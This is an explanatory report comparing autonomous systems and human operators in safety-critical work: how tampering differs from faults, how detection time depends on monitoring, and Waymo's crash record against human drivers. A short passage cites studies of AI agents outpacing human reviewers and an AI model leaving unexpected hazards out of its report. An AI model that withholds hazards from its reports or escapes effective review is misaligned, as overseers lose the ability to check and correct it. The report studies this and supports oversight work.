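# Autonomous systems and human operators in safety-critical work: which is more reliable, and how soon a compromised system is noticed

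## What is being compared, and what counts as compromise

An autonomous system is a machine that senses, decides and acts without a person directing each action. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others include autopilots that land airliners in fog and controllers that keep the pressure steady in a water main. An error in this work can kill someone. Traditionally, a trained person, the operator, either did the job or sat close by, ready to take over.

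Removing the operator raises two questions. Does the machine make fewer harmful errors than the operator did? And does tampering go unnoticed for longer when nobody is watching the machine? A good safety record doesn't show that a machine needs less watching for tampering, because such records mostly come from periods when nobody was attacking the machine.

Smith, Strohmeier and colleagues note in *A View from the Cockpit* that commercial passenger air travel had no recorded deaths in 2017, even though aircraft radio systems almost entirely lack standard security mechanisms. They put the cost of a high-end kit for sending false signals at under $15,000. The safety record can coexist with this weakness because aircraft designers plan for random failures, such as broken parts and human slips, much more than for deliberate attacks. A year without deaths is good evidence about how well aviation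 copes with random failures, but very weak evidence about how it would cope with an attack that nobody attempted.

Another problem with clean safety records is that they don't show how vulnerable a system is to attack. According to *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, an outside attack can do harm only where the system already contains a weakness, typically an ordinary programming mistake such as not checking the length of an input. Such a mistake can go years without causing an accident, so the system can build up a long safety record while remaining as easy to break into as it was on its first day.

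### Who is watching

In the oldest arrangement, a person is in control. The driver of an ordinary car steers, brakes and watches the road, and learns that something is wrong largely through driving, for example when the brakes feel soft or the car pulls to the left.

Under supervision, the machine does the work while a person watches it and can intervene. A control-room operator is a supervisor, and so is a driver whose car keeps its own lane and speed. Watching is only part of the job, which the engineer Thomas Sheridan, in *Automation*, breaks into planning, programming, monitoring, diagnosing, intervening and learning from experience. Supervising is a different job from driving or pumping, not just a lighter version of it. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, made the general point that automation changes what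 people do as well as replacing some of it.

A third possibility is a remote person on call. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes how the driverless taxi company does this. In February 2026 the company had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or roughly one for every 43. The assistants do not monitor the cars continuously. In an ambiguous situation, a car sends an assistant a question, and its software may use or reject the answer.

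The arrangement therefore depends on the car detecting that it needs help. A fallen tree will trigger a request, but a false, ordinary-looking picture of the road gives the car nothing to react to, and until it sends a request, nobody at the company has to be watching. How often cars request help is not public. US Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked seven companies, including Waymo and Tesla, for *Remote Back Seat Operators*, and all seven refused to answer. Most companies' remote staff only give advice, but Tesla told the office that its staff can take over a car and drive it at up to 10 miles per hour.

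Finally, there may be nobody watching. For example, a pumping station may be unstaffed at night, with an engineer reading its log the next morning. Until then, a problem is noticed only if it triggers an automatic alarm or does visible damage.

Research on cars instead uses levels of driving automation, three of which matter for the evidence on attention and attacks. According to *Levels of Automation*, from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, a Level 2 car steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver remains fully responsible and must monitor the road. A Level 3 car handles all the driving, but the driver must be available to take over on request. A Level 4 car needs no human driver within a limited service area.

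At Level 2, therefore, the driver supervises. At Level 3 the driver is roughly on call, expected to take over when the car asks, but the Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* warns that in rare cases, such as a mechanical breakdown, the driver may have to take over without any request. A Level 4 car may have a remote assistant or nobody. In *Investigating drivers’ responses to cyber-attacks while conducting non-driving related tasks*, Ban and Jeon treat the step from Level 3 to Level 4 as the important one for attacks, because a Level 3 car has a person at hand who can regain control, while a Level 4 car has no immediate human oversight.

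The levels come from an engineering standard, SAE International's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), and they describe the role that designers expect a person to play, whatever the person actually does. The glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* likewise treats anyone whom the design expects to pay attention as still driving. That is a sensible way to assign responsibility, but a poor guide to how much the person watches the road. A Level 2 car whose driver is reading a phone still counts as supervised, even though the driver is barely supervising it.

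### A broken sensor and a forged reading

Suppose a pump pushes water into a main. A sensor measures the pressure, which should be 6 bar, and sends the reading to a controller that adjusts the pump's speed. The same reading appears on an operator's screen.

Now the sensor breaks. This is a fault, a failure that nobody intended. With luck the reading drops to zero, the software rejects zero as impossible and an alarm sounds. With less luck the sensor sticks at 6 bar. Customers go to bed, demand falls, the real pressure climbs, and the screen still shows 6. A failure that triggers no alarm is a silent failure. (Avižienis and colleagues call it "unsignaled", and keep "silent" for a system that stops producing any output.)

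In the next case, the same pump has a working sensor, but an intruder is in the network. The intruder records an hour of normal readings, orders the pump to full speed and plays the recording back to the screen. This is a compromise, which means that an outsider or an insider has deliberately altered a system's data, software or commands. To the operator, it looks much like the stuck sensor, or if anything healthier, because the recorded readings fluctuate slightly, as real ones do.

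Official vocabularies make these distinctions differently. Avižienis and colleagues use "fault" for both cases, then separate malicious faults from nonmalicious ones. The glossary of the US standards institute, NIST, defines *tampering* as an intentional, unauthorised act that modifies a system, its intended behaviour or its data, which fits the forged reading almost exactly. Its definition of *compromise* is wider and includes leaked secrets and accidental breaches. The narrow senses are more useful for a question about monitoring, because faults and attackers pose quite different problems for whoever is watching the system.

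A sensor is usually about as likely to fail while the operator is watching the screen as while the operator is away, although parts at a rarely visited site may fail more often because they get less maintenance. An attacker, however, can choose when to act. If a worker reads a mechanical gauge on the pipe once an hour, a random fault will be present for half an hour, on average, before the next reading, while an intruder who knows the schedule can start just after a reading and have nearly the full hour. How much the extra half hour matters depends on how quickly harm builds up, and a model of expected harm can quantify this.

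An attacker can also falsify the display, so the gauge is valuable as an independent channel, a source of information that the fault or the attacker cannot alter along with the main display. Pilots have one in the lights beside a runway, whose colours show whether an aircraft is coming in too high or too low. An attacker can spoof the radio beam that guides the descent, which means sending false signals that the receiver accepts as real, but this does not change the lights.

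Faults and attacks can also differ in how many units they affect. A worn sensor disables one pump, but an intruder who has learned to forge one pump's readings may be able to do the same to every pump of that model, and to the backups, at the same time. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one fault or attack disables many units, or a system and its backup, together. Software errors can also cause such failures because they ship with every copy, but an attacker can look for the weakness that all the units share.

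Detection time runs from the start of the fault or compromise until someone or something recognises that the system is wrong. It is often easy to calculate for faults. Smith and colleagues mention a Delta Air Lines aircraft that took off in March 2011 with its transponder inactive, so it was not broadcasting its position and identity. Nobody noticed for ten minutes, during which it flew close to three other aircraft. For a compromise, it is harder to decide when to start counting. An intruder may sit in a network for months before changing anything, so a detection time measured from the break-in can be much longer than one measured from the first forged reading.

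### Noticing, recognising and acting

Studies of attacks often report a single number for how well people "detected" or "responded to" them. That number can cover three separate steps: noticing something odd, recognising it as an attack, and acting correctly. These correspond loosely to Sheridan's monitoring, diagnosing and intervening.

An operator at the pump may notice that the screen shows 6 bar while the gauge on the pipe shows 9. The operator naturally concludes that the sensor is broken and has a technician replace it. If an attacker is forging the readings in the network, the screen will still be wrong with the new sensor. Detection time ends when the operator notices that the system is wrong, even though the operator has not recognised the attack and so has chosen a remedy that only fixes a broken sensor.

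People can fail at each step for different reasons. Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than its real failure risk warrants, and a complacent operator never walks over to the gauge. Automation bias means relying on a machine's advice, or on the absence of a warning, despite contrary evidence. An operator with that bias reads 9 bar on the gauge and decides the gauge must be wrong because the alarm has not gone off. Psychologists use the broader term situation awareness for knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A person can know what is happening without knowing the other two.

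Operators can respond correctly to an attack without recognising it. Smith and colleagues put 30 airline pilots in a flight simulator and attacked their instruments with false signals. Most of the pilots treated the attacks as equipment faults, and none had a major incident. Their training in equipment faults helped them respond, but it did not always help them identify the cause. The pilots knew the study was about cyber attacks, so a crew on an ordinary flight would presumably find the diagnosis harder.

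Ban and Jeon report that in an earlier study of Level 3 driving, by Aliebrahimi and Miller, some drivers recognised a cyber attack but did nothing to correct it. Those drivers would have counted as successes in a study that measured only recognition.

Ban and Jeon define response time as the time from the launch of the attack to when the driver starts to press a pedal. This is a reasonable measure, but it doesn't distinguish drivers who brake because they vaguely sense that something is off from those who have correctly worked out that the warning on the screen is false.

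### The operator can be attacked too

Operators can protect a system, but people with legitimate access are also a way into it. An attacker can deceive them with false information or threaten them, and some mean harm themselves. In their list of what surrounds a working system, Avižienis and colleagues note that some authorised people may lack competence or have malicious objectives, and they include corrupt insiders among the intruders. Accident investigators have attributed a few airline crashes to deliberate action by a pilot.

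Deception works especially well where the rules leave the operator no discretion. When an aircraft's collision-avoidance system issues an order to climb, the pilot has to comply within seconds, so even an honest and competent pilot will follow a false order.

Remote assistants are exposed in the same way. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. The error was apparently honest, but the companies had all told the office that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and this car did not. An attacker who posed as an assistant, or bribed one, might get the same result. Removing people from the loop therefore removes both a possible route of attack and someone watching the system, and which matters more will vary by system.

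### Trusted to do what?

We can say whether a system can be trusted only after naming a task, a set of conditions and a comparison. Avižienis and colleagues define dependability as the ability to deliver service that can justifiably be trusted. They require the justification to state how frequent and how severe failures may be, for which classes of faults, and in what environment. If a specification for the pump controller covers broken sensors and power cuts but not forged readings, meeting it perfectly justifies trusting the controller only against those two faults.

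Regulators tend to grant permission piecemeal. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A*, dated 14 August 2026, approved an updated passenger safety plan. Waymo had submitted the plan because it was expanding its operational design domain (the places and conditions in which a system is designed to drive) and adding a vehicle called the Ojai. The approval concerns those conditions and that vehicle, not driverless cars in general.

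The usual yardstick for errors is a human benchmark, the accident rate of human operators in similar work, and the result depends heavily on which humans it includes. The average for all drivers combines sober and drunk driving, on motorways and in city centres, so a driverless car that stays in the city should be compared with people who drive there. For tampering, the comparison is with a person watching the system, and it unfairly favours the human if it assumes an operator who never looks away. In the pump example, we should ask whether a forged reading would go unnoticed for longer under the controller alone than under the person who actually works the night shift, eight hours into an uneventful shift.

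## What theory predicts about errors, attention and detection time

*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, makes the classic argument about people who monitor machines. It mainly covers process plants, where software holds temperatures and pressures steady, but takes some examples from aircraft cockpits. Designers automate a plant to eliminate the problem of unreliable operators, but they can make that problem worse. Bainbridge called this an irony because the result is the direct opposite of what was expected.

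### Bainbridge's argument

Designers make mistakes too, and Bainbridge thought these could be a major source of trouble in a running plant. Designers also automate only the parts of a job that they know how to specify, and leave the rest to the operator. The operator's job is then mostly to check that the automatic system is working and to take over, or call someone more experienced, when it isn't.

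People are poor at monitoring automated systems. Bainbridge cited vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happened on it. Monitoring therefore requires an automatic alarm, but someone still has to notice if the alarm fails, and operators do not check a system well after it has run acceptably for a long time. Making them keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can copy down a number without taking it in.

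If a plant uses a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more variables into account, even a perfectly alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable, using the human judgement that the designer thought was not good enough to run the plant.

Operators need practice to take over a process, and automation removes that practice. A skilled operator moves a process to a new level with few adjustments, while a novice overshoots and makes it oscillate. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may handle the plant like a novice, and may struggle to tell whether an odd response comes from a fault in the plant or from poor control. Operators also need up-to-date knowledge of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes before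 their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator just summoned by an alarm has no such feel, and has to act when the plant is behaving abnormally and controlling it takes more skill than usual.

Both problems get worse as automation improves, because a system that rarely fails gives people less practice and less reason to watch it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training. She suggested that operators take manual control for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator where that was impractical. However, simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, which will often include new kinds of attack. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they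 should not build the plant.

### The replies

Bainbridge wrote a few years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which had led to calls for removing operators altogether. Strauch argues in *Ironies of Automation* (2017), a tribute that borrows her title, that the problems she described remain unsolved. Baxter, Rooksby and colleagues had reached much the same view in *The ironies of automation... still going strong at 30?* (2012).

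It is less settled whether the argument holds for trained professionals in realistic work. In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues defend the lumberjack effect, named for the idea that taller trees fall harder. They argue that more automation improves routine performance and reduces workload, but that performance drops further when the automation fails. An earlier meta-analysis of 18 studies, by some of the same researchers, found this pattern, along with a loss of situation awareness. They concede that the meta-analysis lacked studies of real operators in complex workplaces.

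In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the idea on licensed crews in a full nuclear control-room simulator. Situation awareness rose with more automation, and the crews handled failures no worse. Wickens and colleagues reply that a plant valve failed in the experiment, while the software guiding the crews through their procedures kept working. They also suspect that eight crews per condition were too few to reveal a difference. Their first objection is a strong one for tampering, because the software people rely on is often what has gone wrong in those cases, and the experiment didn't test misleading software.

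Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, object to treating human variability mainly as a source of error. In their view, most systems work only because people adjust to what the designers failed to foresee. They cite anaesthetic teams who reconfigured a new monitoring display before every operation because they otherwise could not follow rapid changes in blood pressure. This affects any comparison of error rates, because if people were quietly compensating for a machine's gaps while it built up its safety record, it will do worse without them.

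Later work extends Bainbridge's argument to artificial intelligence. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, described five new ironies in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023). In the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Five AI paradoxes*, Endsley says that people monitoring AI find it hard to concentrate, especially when the system works well. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks in many steps, produce material faster than users can review it, and that users who face one approval request after another stop paying close attention to what they approve. It is a position paper that draws on other people's studies. The agents it describes are harder to check than a plant controller, which follows written rules, because nobody can list in advance everything an agent might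 do.

### Expected harm per hour

Bainbridge's argument suggests that detection gets slower as automation improves, but not whether the delay outweighs the errors that automation prevents. A simple model makes the comparison explicit:

H = E + c × k × D

H is the expected harm per hour of operation. E is the harm from ordinary errors, which is the error rate times the average harm per error. The other term is the harm from tampering, where c is how often a compromise occurs, k is the harm it does per undetected hour, and D is the mean detection time in hours.

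The numbers in this example are invented. Over a million hours, ordinary errors cause 10 units of harm under human control and 2 under an autonomous system. Attackers compromise the autonomous system 0.1 times per million hours, and each compromise causes 20 units of harm for every hour it goes undetected. If detection takes 5 minutes, tampering adds about 0.2 units, bringing the autonomous system's total to about 2.2. If detection takes 5 hours, tampering adds 10 units and the total is 12, which is worse than human control. The two cause equal harm when detection takes 4 hours.

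The example has so far favored human control by assuming that it has no such attack path. Suppose instead that attackers compromise the human-run system just as often and do the same damage per hour, but an operator actively controlling it notices within an hour. The harm under human control is then 12, and the break-even detection time rises to 5 hours. If the operator relies on the same forged screen and takes as long to notice as someone monitoring the autonomous system, tampering causes equal harm in both cases, and the two systems differ only in ordinary errors. Attacks that deceive or bribe an operator add harm only under human control.

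### How looking shortens detection

Detection time depends on how often somebody looks and how likely they are to notice the problem each time. Suppose a person looks at the system g times an hour, at irregular moments, and notices the problem with probability p on each look. Successful looks then come at an average rate of gp an hour, so the mean detection time is 1/(gp) hours. If p is 0.2, the mean is 5 minutes with sixty looks an hour and 5 hours with one look an hour.

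The table applies this to the invented example, in which human control costs 10.

| Looks per hour (p = 0.2) | Mean detection time | Harm from tampering | Total for the autonomous system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 minutes | 0.17 | 2.17 |
| 5 | 1 hour | 2 | 4 |
| 1.25 | 4 hours | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 hours | 10 | 12 |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few looks. Going from one look an hour to five saves 8 units, while going from five to sixty saves less than 2. On these numbers, the case for having somebody look occasionally is strong, and the case for constant watching is much weaker.

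If the hourly look comes at a fixed time, the mean detection time for a random fault falls from 5 hours to 4.5, but an attack launched just after a look still goes unnoticed for 5 hours on average. Reliability engineers use a version of this model in which every inspection finds the fault. *Optimization of On-condition Thresholds for a System of Degrading Components* (2019), for example, counts downtime from a failure to the next inspection.

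A mean can hide some very long delays. At one look an hour, about 11% of compromises would survive ten looks.

### Why people miss rare events

Rarity lowers both g and p. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) describes a model in which visual attention depends on how conspicuous something is, how much effort it takes to look, how much the person expects to see there, and how valuable the information is. People expect to see little on a display where nothing ever happens, so they look at it less.

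Looking less often can be sensible, so a long detection time does not prove automation complacency. If each look takes a fixed effort a, measured in the same units as harm, then the rate of looking that minimises the sum of effort and harm from tampering is √(ck/(ap)). If compromises become a hundred times rarer, this rate falls tenfold, and the mean detection time rises tenfold even for an ideal operator.

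The ideal monitoring rate depends on the costs in the model. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best monitoring pattern for a simulated flight with one automated task and found that it did not depend on how reliable the automation was. In data from an earlier experiment, people with highly reliable automation monitored inefficiently but improved over time, which is hard to reconcile with growing complacency. In *Supervisory sampling and control*, people who chose when to check a process also departed from the best strategy in consistent ways.

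The effect on p comes from how people weigh evidence. Signal detection theory, which Wang and Pinto also cover, distinguishes between how well a person can tell a signal from noise and how much evidence they want before reporting one. At a water pump, a slightly odd pressure reading nearly always means an ageing sensor. An operator who has learned this will want a lot of evidence before suspecting an intruder, and so will miss more real intrusions.

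The two terms of the harm formula are therefore linked. In the invented system, when the operator looks twice an hour, detection takes 2.5 hours on average and the total harm is 2 + 5 = 7. Suppose engineers halve the ordinary errors and the operator, who now has less reason to worry, looks only once an hour. The total harm rises to 1 + 10 = 11, even though the machine itself has improved. Whether people's attention drops that steeply is a question for experiments.

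### When the display is forged

If an intruder forges the display, as has happened in real attacks on industrial plants, and the operator has no other source of information, then p is zero. Even with sixty looks an hour, the operator won't notice the compromise until it does visible damage.

*Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012) states formally that an attack is undetectable if some normal operating condition would produce exactly the same output. Replayed pump readings meet this condition because they match those of a real quiet night. Neither a computer nor an operator, however skilled, can detect the attack from this data alone.

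Detection rates from separate channels add up, so an independent channel can make up for a useless screen. Suppose the operator looks at a forged screen sixty times an hour and walks to a mechanical gauge once every two hours, with an 80% chance of spotting the problem at the gauge. The screen contributes no detections, however often the operator looks at it, and the gauge contributes 0.4 an hour, so the mean detection time is 2.5 hours.

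Bainbridge endorsed a suggestion that plants wire the displays for their main process information directly and use software displays only for detail. She was worried about computers breaking down, but an intruder in the computer network would also have trouble altering a dial that bypasses the network. This protection is lost if the gauge sends its reading through the same network. It also depends on the operator believing the gauge over the screen, which someone with automation bias may not do.

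Control systems can hide faults even without an attacker. If a water main leaks, the controller speeds up the pump, so the pressure stays normal until the pump reaches its limit. Bainbridge called this camouflage and argued that automatic systems should fail obviously.

### Adding an automatic detector

Suppose software checks the system m times an hour and catches a compromise with probability q at each check. If its successes are independent of the operator's, the mean detection time becomes 1/(gp + mq) hours. A detector that checks every minute with a 5% chance of success takes 20 minutes on average when working alone. Adding an operator who looks once an hour (g = 1) with a 20% chance of noticing the compromise (p = 0.2) reduces the mean to just under 19 minutes, so the operator seems to add little.

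That conclusion changes if the detector cannot detect some attacks. Suppose it can detect nine in ten, and the operator is equally likely to notice any of them. The mean detection time is then about 47 minutes, and the attacks the detector cannot detect account for almost two thirds of it. With no operator, those attacks would continue until they did visible damage. In this model, the operator is useful almost entirely for noticing them.

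A trusting operator is also least prepared for those attacks. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) describes how an AI model with one assigned task can leave unexpected hazards out of its report, and argues that a person who trusts the model is then badly placed to notice them. If installing a detector makes people look less, the detector's benefit is smaller than the formula suggests, and false alarms reduce it further.

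### One flaw in a whole fleet

If 1,000 drivers each have an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of crashing on any given day, they average one crash a day and have more than six in a day only about once in three decades. If 1,000 driverless cars share a flaw that makes them all crash on one day in 1,000, and none crash on the other days, they also average one crash a day. The harm formula therefore gives the same result for both groups.

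The fleet and the drivers differ a great deal in practice. The fleet has a nearly even chance (48%) of going two years without a crash, so its record could look perfect even if its true average were no better than the drivers'. When the fleet does fail, ambulances and hospitals have to deal with 1,000 crashes at once. Remote support is also sized for problems that arrive one at a time. Waymo has roughly one assistant for every 43 cars, and at that ratio most cars would have to wait if they all asked for help together.

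Human errors are not fully independent either, because people share training and procedures and sometimes lack the same information. Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority, investigations attributed both crashes to a new system that pushed the nose down automatically. Hollnagel and Dekker add that nobody had told the pilots or the airlines that this software existed.

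Shared software has one large advantage over human habits, which have to change one person at a time, because a single correction can repair every copy. Detecting a problem early in one car can protect all the others if the company can stop or update the fleet quickly. An attacker can undermine this by planting a change quietly and triggering it everywhere at once, so that every car is already affected when the first visible sign appears.

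### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that harm builds up steadily. That may be roughly right for contaminated water, but an attack that steers a car into a wall does all its damage in a second or two, and no supervisor can look often enough to prevent it. An intruder may instead go undetected for months without doing harm, then do enormous damage in one night.

It also treats harm as ending at detection, but somebody still has to regain control, and the loss of skill that Bainbridge described can slow this down. If an out-of-practice operator in the invented example needs another half hour to stabilise the system, the total harm with 5-minute detection rises by 1 unit, from about 2.2 to 3.2.

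Another weak assumption is that every look has the same chance of success. An average p of 0.2 could mean that each look has a one-in-five chance of exposing any attack, in which case the mean detection time at one look an hour is 5 hours. It could also mean that one attack in five is obvious at a glance and the other four are never found by looking. An experiment that gives each participant a single chance to notice an attack can't distinguish between these cases.

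Finally, c depends on which systems attackers choose to target, unlike a sensor's failure rate, which is roughly fixed. Attackers who need hours of undetected access will prefer systems that nobody watches. Compromises will then be most frequent where detection is slowest, so multiplying an average compromise rate by an average detection time will understate the harm.

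## Crash records of driverless cars and human drivers

Driverless taxis have driven far enough to give a decent estimate of the harm formula's first term, ordinary errors. Nearly all the evidence comes from one company, Waymo, whose cars covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. Waymo estimates that its cars had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off.

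### How to compare crash rates

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by the miles driven. A crash count alone is little use for judging safety, since a growing fleet can have more crashes each year even if it is getting safer.

The comparison also depends on what counts as a crash. Driverless operators have had to report even very minor contact to NHTSA, while most human crash data come from police reports, and people rarely call the police about a scratched bumper. In 41% of the vehicle collisions that Waymo reported, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mile per hour. The comparison is fairer for outcomes that both sources record reasonably well, such as injuries and airbag deployments.

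The human benchmark for a driverless fleet should be crashed vehicles per mile rather than crashes per mile. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. A driverless fleet's crash rate is the second kind of figure, because it is calculated from only the fleet's own cars and miles. In 2022 the United States had 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Using the first number as the benchmark would make a driverless fleet look about 70% worse, compared with human drivers, than it is.

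Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports and mileage estimates for the counties where it operates. The comparison covers only passenger vehicles on surface streets, so freeway driving is excluded for both humans and Waymo. Waymo gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile. The benchmark for injury crashes is much higher in San Francisco (6.71 per million miles) than in Phoenix (1.95).

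The last adjustment is for unreported crashes. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury-crash rate to 3.77 per million miles across all its cities. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.56, and Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which if anything favours the human drivers.

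Waymo can't adjust the comparison for time of day, even though crash rates are higher late at night, because the human mileage data are annual averages. The crash count also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo. Police data omit untouched vehicles too, so the comparison stays even, but neither side's figures include a car whose odd manoeuvre makes two other drivers collide.

### Three serious crashes

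Waymo publishes its serious-injury result as a percentage reduction and as "55 fewer" crashes. The exact reduction is 94.82%, so human drivers would have had about 58 crashes (55 ÷ 0.9482), and Waymo had about 3.

The same calculation works for the other outcomes. The intervals in the last column treat crashes as independent and the human benchmark as exact.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
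|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

With only three serious crashes counted, the estimate is very uncertain. The interval for Waymo's rate of such crashes runs from about a hundredth to about a seventh of the human rate, so even the upper end is a large improvement.

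The figures for single cities are much weaker evidence. In Atlanta, Waymo's reported reduction in serious crashes is 100%, but human drivers would have had only about two such crashes over the same mileage. A fleet no safer than those drivers would have had about a 15% chance of having none.

In an earlier snapshot, through December 2025, Waymo reported 92% fewer serious crashes than expected, or 35 fewer, which implies 3 crashes against an expected 38. In another, through March 2026, Waymo (2026) reported 94% fewer, or 47 fewer, which implies 3 against 50. The number of serious crashes apparently stayed at three while the fleet drove another 100 million miles, so the percentage rose because the expected number did. Some serious crashes may not have been counted yet, since Waymo lists a case as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. With five more, the reduction through March would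 still be 84%.

### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit that US car insurers fund, analyzed the federal crash reports for 2021 to 2024. Its researchers removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and cases where the automation was switched off. They then judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each remaining crash to the police, and found that 22% of 736 crashes met that standard. According to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), 64 of these involved a Waymo with no human driver, over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the human rate as 4.06 per million miles.

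The 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's figures, mainly because it covers a different set of crashes, including many in which nobody was hurt. For injury crashes alone, IIHS found an 81% reduction, almost the same as Waymo's 82%. This agreement is probably the best reason to believe Waymo's numbers.

The results varied widely by city, however. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than human drivers' in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. It was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own data show 90% fewer injury crashes in San Francisco. The two San Francisco results cover different crashes and years, so both could be right.

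Waymo's method passed peer review at an earlier stage, when its researchers Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues published a comparison covering 56.7 million miles in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. They divided crashes into eleven types. Jang notes in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) that collisions between vehicles at intersections fell the most. An earlier paper, covering 7.1 million miles, reported 80% fewer injury crashes. Since then, the mileage has grown almost fortyfold and the estimate has barely changed.

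The intersection result has held up too. Through June 2026 Waymo had 15 injury crashes of that type, where 404 were expected. The reduction was much smaller for front-to-rear collisions, with 88 against an expected 169, and these now make up nearly half of its injury crashes. Other drivers seem to cause most of them. In the more serious rear-end crashes of driverless cars, Jang found that the driverless car was hit from behind about eight times as often as it hit the vehicle ahead. For human drivers the two are equally common. Jang found no sign, in how the cars were moving at impact, that abrupt braking by the driverless cars had contributed to these collisions.

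### How many miles it takes to judge deaths

Deaths are too rare for any of these methods to work well yet. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the US rate at about 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles. At a rate of 1.3, we would expect about 3.5 deaths if humans had driven Waymo's 271 million miles. This comparison is rough because the national figure includes rural roads and freeways, and it counts deaths, while Waymo counts crashes involving its cars.

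Waymo's cars were involved in two fatal crashes over that distance. In January 2025, a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died, as Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to Boing Boing (2025). A third person died in Dallas in August 2026, outside the period and the cities in Waymo's data. A car hit a man and knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Westword reports that the Waymo was not considered at fault in any of the three crashes.

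Dropping these crashes from the count for that reason would be wrong, because the human benchmark also includes drivers who were hit through no fault of their own. The city figures imply that two of the three serious crashes were in San Francisco and one was in the Phoenix area, which includes Tempe, so two of the three were presumably the fatal crashes, in which a human driver hit a Waymo from behind.

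Two fatal crashes against an expected 3.5 are very weak evidence that the fleet is safer than the average driver, because a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as that driver would have two or fewer about a third of the time.

A fleet must drive 230 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is below 1.3 per 100 million miles. If it has two deaths, it must drive about 480 million. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) explains that smaller differences in safety take more miles to detect. A fleet with 80% fewer deaths than human drivers would very likely pass the test at 480 million miles, but one with 50% fewer would need about 1.6 billion miles for an 80% chance of passing. At the 4 million miles a week it was driving in June 2026, Waymo would reach 480 million miles in the middle of 2027 and 1.6 billion near the end of 2032, or sooner if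 its fleet keeps growing.

Waymo acknowledges that its cars have driven too few miles for it to report deaths separately. Instead, it tested its software in simulated reconstructions of fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence that the cars avoid the mistakes that cause deaths now. The simulation can't reveal new kinds of fatal mistake, because every reconstructed crash began with a human error.

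### Objections to the comparison

Quartz reports that critics have asked for more independent evaluation because Waymo or its partners produced much of the data. Waymo replies that it uses crash reports it must file by law, and that anyone can download the list and repeat the analysis. The IIHS study largely answers this objection, but not fully, because IIHS also relied on mileage that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and Waymo's staff write the crash reports.

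A second complaint is that the cars drive on easy roads. This is a fair objection to applying the 95% figure to freeways, blizzards or country lanes, because the cars stick to mapped urban streets in cities with little snow. But Waymo compares them with people driving in the same parts of the same cities, and dense city streets are not especially easy.

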